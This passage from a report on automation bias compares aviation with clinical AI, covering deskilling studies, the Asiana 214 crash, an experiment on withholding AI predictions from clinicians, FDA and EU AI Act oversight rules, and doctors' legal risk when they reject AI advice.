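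An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal", but notes that it comes from one centre and some of the researchers developed the software. A more basic problem is that endoscopists can improve a lot in three years for reasons unrelated to AI. That improvement could have masked a modest loss of skill, but would probably not have masked a drop of six points in three months for that long.

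The Polish result is therefore an early warning that later studies have not confirmed. To settle the question, researchers could take AI away from randomly chosen endoscopists for one day each month, and later from all of them permanently. If the loss of skill lasts only while people use AI, detection should fall on the days without it and recover after it is permanently removed. Neither later study could show both effects, because Pedersen and colleagues had no colonoscopies without AI in the middle phase and Okumura's endoscopists never stopped using it.

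### Learning with AI from the start

Trainees who have always had AI may never acquire some clinical skills. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, call this "never-skilling" and think it is a more fundamental concern for young clinicians than deskilling, the loss of skills they already have. The team, which includes doctors and flight safety staff from Lufthansa, compares these clinicians to the "children of the magenta line", pilots who became so dependent on automation that they lacked the skill and confidence to fly by hand.

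The Norwegian trial offers limited reassurance. Its inexperienced endoscopists benefited most from AI and were no worse without it afterwards, but each had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. It therefore doesn't show how well someone would perform unaided after doing their first 100 with AI. Casner's study of pilots leaves a similar gap, because its participants had learned to navigate before they came to depend on the map.

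Ong and colleagues present the Polish study as a medical parallel to pilots' loss of skill, and write that such loss is predictable and reversible if people address it. Colonoscopy research doesn't yet show that the loss is predictable or reversible, because researchers disagree about whether endoscopists lost skill at all and haven't followed the same endoscopists through a decline and recovery.

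### Which cockpit effects clinicians share

The best-supported parallel is with the air traffic controllers. Like them, the British mammogram readers searched less when the aid had missed something and were less likely to find it themselves. The radiologists in Gommers's experiment also searched less of the breast with AI, so this change in attention is unlikely to be limited to one group of readers. But the change probably explains only part of the harm, because the British readers' eye movements changed so little.

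Clinical studies have not yet matched the cockpit findings on tunnelling and rated workload, or Casner's finding that pilots lost thinking skills. This kind of loss may matter most as physicians start to use language models for diagnosis. To study it, researchers would have to test physicians on difficult cases without AI, let them use a language model for a year or two, and then test them again without it.

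## Countermeasures and rules, in cockpits and in clinics

Airline pilots have to train in simulators throughout their careers, but most doctors face no further test of their diagnostic skill after passing their specialty exams. Ong and colleagues, the team of doctors and Lufthansa safety staff, want medicine to copy more of what airlines do. Whether medicine should do so depends partly on how well these measures work for pilots.

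### What aviation built

Ong and colleagues date aviation's reforms to the late 1970s and 1980s, and write that they had become normal practice by the late 1990s. Some of these reforms restrict the automation. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system outside its certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind.

Other measures are meant to keep pilots skilled and attentive. The European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights when the weather is good or the workload is low. Pilots also record their altitude, fuel and time to destination at regular intervals and compare them with the flight plan, so they have to look at the figures. If they no longer understand what the automation is doing, they are supposed to switch it off step by step until they understand it again.

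### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, in weather clear enough to land by sight. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes how the crew lost track of their speed. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to descend faster. The aircraft began to climb instead, because it was below the altitude set in the autopilot. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode that no longer controlled speed. None of the three pilots watching the instruments noticed the change.

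At 500 feet the airspeed was correct, but it was still falling. The engines were idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700, so the crew should have abandoned the landing. They noticed the problem at about 200 feet but didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late.

The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring of airspeed to "expectancy, increased workload, fatigue, and automation reliance". It also criticised the airline's training, including the pilot's training in visual approaches, and Boeing's description of the automation. It made 27 recommendations, 15 of them to the FAA.

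As on Flight 401 four decades earlier, a pilot had changed what the automation was doing by moving the controls, and nobody noticed the indication. The rule to switch off automation one doesn't understand didn't help, because these pilots didn't know they had misunderstood it. But we can't conclude from one crash that the reforms failed, since they may have made such accidents much rarer.

### Which measures have evidence behind them

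Ong and colleagues present aviation's measures as lessons from experience and report no trials of them. They note that the death rate among airline passengers has halved every decade, but aircraft and air traffic control also improved over that period, so the trend doesn't show which measures worked.

Some of the experiments on pilots and students provide indirect evidence about countermeasures. Casner asked pilots to pick out landmarks, a task similar to comparing the flight with the plan, and those pilots had a better idea of where they were. But the comparison needs an independent source, which the hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* lacked.

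Simulated failures also have some support from the life-support experiments, provided that a simulator programme includes several kinds of failure.

The evidence for hand-flying is weaker. Judging by Casner's 2014 study, flying by hand on a clear day may exercise the skill that least needs practice. Hand-flying might help more if pilots also switched off the map display.

No experiment in this report tests certified limits, but they confine the automation to conditions in which engineers have shown that it rarely fails, so they should reduce harm even if pilots get no better at noticing failures. Training can't do that, and it can't fully make up for a confusing display. Kahn and colleagues conclude from Boeing and Airbus accidents that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

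### Proposals for clinics

Ong and colleagues propose that clinicians do a minimum amount of work without AI, as pilots do some flying by hand. Hospitals would use these cases to check whether each clinician's unaided performance was declining. British screening for diabetic eye disease already regularly tests the people who grade its images, but such testing is rare elsewhere. Trainees might not get AI until they had shown basic competence.

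The team also wants simulations in which the AI fails, so that clinicians can practise deciding when to override it and discuss their decisions afterwards. Where AI has become routine, hospitals could introduce "surprise breaks" from it to see whether staff can still work safely.

All this is opinion informed by experience, and some of it would be hard to carry out. Suppose a hospital wanted to detect a fall in one endoscopist's adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, about the size of the fall in Poland. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the hospital would need results from roughly 800 colonoscopies done by that endoscopist without AI before the fall and another 800 after it. A hospital could measure a whole department this way, but test videos with known answers would work better for individuals.

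The team's suggestion that hospitals monitor how often clinicians agree with the AI has a different problem, because agreement rates are informative only if someone later finds out which answers were right. If the AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, a clinician who accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one agrees with it 95% of the time, and so does one who accepts all five wrong answers and rejects five right ones.

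If the AI helps patients, breaks from it also take that help away. With AI, radiologists in the Swedish screening trial found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If a programme read one set of mammograms in 20 without AI, it would find about seven fewer cancers at screening for every 100,000 women. That loss might be acceptable if it kept radiologists able to work alone, but nobody has shown that one in 20 would be enough.

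### Where the comparison breaks down

A pilot who flies too slowly finds out within seconds or minutes, but a radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out for a year or more, and may never find out if the patient goes to another hospital. Clinicians will therefore often not see the aid fail, an experience that made people more careful in the laboratory. Prompt feedback isn't enough, however, as the nurses in Choudhury's pilot study showed.

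Patients also vary more than aircraft of the same model do. Two patients with the same disease may have different symptoms and want different things from treatment. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this and add that aviation has well-funded central bodies to enforce its safety rules, while health care is more fragmented.

Arthur Lazarus, a psychiatrist, makes a broader objection in the essay *AI in medicine vs. aviation* (2026). An automatic landing has a fixed runway and predictable physics, and he argues that a difficult diagnosis has nothing equivalent. This is a good argument against handing diagnosis over to a machine, but Ong and colleagues propose a "digital copilot" with the clinician in command. Lazarus's preferred model is also a pilot who knows when to question the instruments.

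Lazarus also argues that responsibility is clear in aviation but unclear in medicine. The difference may be smaller than that, because after Asiana 214 crashed, the NTSB found fault with the pilots, the airline's training and the manufacturer's documentation.

The most serious difference, at least for language models, is that they have no certified limits like those for automatic landing. An engineer can test a landing system in stronger and stronger crosswinds and write down where it stops being safe. For a model that answers questions about any disease, there is no obvious equivalent of the crosswind to measure. Ong and colleagues leave open whether engineers can build generative AI that stays within defined limits and indicates when it is uncertain. A hospital could still set cruder limits, for instance by allowing a model only for conditions on which the hospital had tested it.

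### Withholding the AI's answer

An AI system could also withhold an answer that is likely to do harm. Most research on this idea has used simulations, which assume that clinicians who get no answer will decide as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

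The clinicians read descriptions of real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient can have any combination of these, and each cause has its own standard treatment. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely each cause was and chose treatments.

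Each clinician did three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI gave a separate score for each cause. In three of the six cases, at least one score came from a set of 28 predictions, about 90% of which were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see these predictions. For the other 134, the screen replaced each one with a message that the model "defers to you" on that cause, and still showed the other scores. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message didn't rule out the condition.

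The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions for which the AI's prediction was in the mostly wrong set.

| | Without AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated patients who didn't have the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat patients who had it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
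| Missed the diagnosis when the patient had it | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. The rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, while the rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating respiratory failure may be more harmful than overtreating it.

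The study's title adds that withholding "increases false negatives", but this is true only compared with no AI. Clinicians who saw the wrong predictions missed treatments just as often. The comparison with no AI is also the less reliable of the two, because the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. On diagnostic accuracy, the planned main measure, withholding the predictions brought clinicians almost back to their level without AI.

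It is not clear why clinicians undertreated. They may have taken the missing AI score as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it wasn't one. Or the causes that still had scores may have come to mind more easily. The rate of missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. People may learn with experience to interpret a missing score correctly, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

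Withholding the bad predictions seems to have done more good than harm. About 91% of the AI's other 107 predictions were right, and clinicians did better with them. If we weight the results by the number of predictions in each set, clinicians would make the correct treatment decision about 73% of the time without AI, 75% with every prediction shown, and 77% with the bad ones withheld.

A real system couldn't do this as well, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and a working system would have to rely on its own estimates of certainty. If designers could tell that a yes-or-no prediction was more likely to be wrong than right, they could reverse it. So if a system's estimates are sound and it withholds its least certain predictions, those predictions will still be right at least half the time.

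In this study, withholding a mostly wrong prediction raised accuracy by about five points, and showing a mostly right one also raised it by about five. If half the withheld predictions were right, the gains and losses would roughly cancel. The loss from withholding correct predictions might be smaller, because clinicians may pay little attention to a score near the middle of the scale. Still, the experiment probably shows the most that withholding can achieve. It supports displaying uncertainty, which helped pilots with the icing aid, at least as much as it supports withholding predictions.

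### Judging first

Another design makes the clinician record an independent judgement before the advice appears.

The dermatologists' results suggest that this protects people from wrong advice but also makes them reject good advice. Everett's trial of the two orders can't settle the matter, because it included no planted errors.

Even if judging first doesn't improve decisions, it could help a hospital track how well clinicians perform unaided. Every case would produce both an unaided answer and an aided one, so no patient would have to go without the AI. The unaided answers might understate what clinicians can do, however, because someone who knows that help is coming may try less hard the first time. Recording a judgement also takes time, and the design doesn't suit systems that act before the clinician does, such as software that selects which mammograms need a second reader.

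### The American rules

Software for doctors counts as a medical device in the United States unless it meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information and support a professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, without relying primarily on them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

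The FDA states that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users don't have time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore can't meet the fourth criterion and remains a regulated device. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from ordinary test results, but it does regulate one that predicts whether either will occur within the next 24 hours.

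Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, objects that the FDA supports this concern with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. That is thin support for a rule about medicine, but later clinical research is partly consistent with the concern. Time pressure made the AI's mistakes more damaging for pathologists, although harder cases and interruptions didn't make medical students rely more on prescribing alerts.

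The FDA has relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 it reasoned that automation bias is more likely when software gives one answer than when it gives a list, as the law firm Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) explains. Sidley replied that padding a list with unlikely options could do more harm than good. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

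The airline pilots considered fewer routes once a computer had proposed one, which is some evidence for the FDA's earlier view. But none of the clinical experiments described here compared a single recommendation with a list, so it is hard to say which policy is better for patients.

As a result, the FDA still regulates most of the best-tested AI, including software that marks mammograms or draws boxes around polyps. A language model that suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and test results could escape regulation if it lets the doctor review the basis for its suggestions.

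This relies heavily on the doctor actually doing so, and the life-support experiments showed that people who open the contrary evidence can still follow wrong advice. The FDA recommends that developers describe how they built and tested the software, and says they may sometimes need to test its usability. A stricter rule would require them to show that clinicians catch its mistakes.

### The European rules

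Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

Skitka took the same approach when briefing students, which reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. If clinicians respond similarly, awareness would protect patients least when the AI fails to mark their cancers.

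*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can put a warning in the manual but can't decide how many scans a radiologist has to read in an afternoon. Hospitals do have a separate duty to promote AI literacy, but legislators softened it in 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), organisations must take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI but needn't guarantee any particular level of it.

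The high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical AI. They were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed this to 2 August 2028. Simple devices that makers certify themselves fall outside the high-risk category, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

Article 14 may never apply to most medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the medical device rules. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, all but a few provisions of the AI Act would then stop applying to medical devices. The European Parliament was due to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

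### The cost of disagreeing

Both sets of rules assume that a doctor is free to reject the AI's advice, but doing so may weaken the doctor's position in court. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (November 2026) reported on experiments in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues showed simulated malpractice cases to mock jurors.

In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided against the radiologist. In another case, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% sided against the radiologist. Both percentages were lower when the AI had also missed the problem.

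This gives doctors a reason to agree with the AI whether it flags something or not. If it flags a spot the radiologist thinks is harmless, ordering another scan carries little risk for the radiologist, while ignoring the flag could lose a lawsuit. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary tests for this reason. If the AI flags nothing and the radiologist misses a cancer, the AI's agreement gives the radiologist some protection.

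The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable, because a warning is evidence and a careful doctor should take another look. How much the warning should count depends on how often the AI is wrong. As an invented example, suppose 10 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the software flags nine of them along with 90 healthy scans. A radiologist who dismissed all 99 flags would be right 90 times, but only the nine patients with bleeds would have a reason to sue. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, which suggests that some had assumed the AI was nearly always right.

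Bernstein's team also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, though it may take as much time as the AI saves. A recorded first judgement might also help a doctor in court by showing that the doctor examined the scan independently. But it could hurt the doctor's case if it showed that the doctor was right at first and then changed the judgement to match the AI's.

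The American Medical Association wants laws that protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients, and that require AI companies to carry insurance and disclose how well their products perform. If the liability protection covered doctors who followed wrong advice but not those who reasonably rejected advice that turned out to be right, doctors would have one more reason to defer to the AI.
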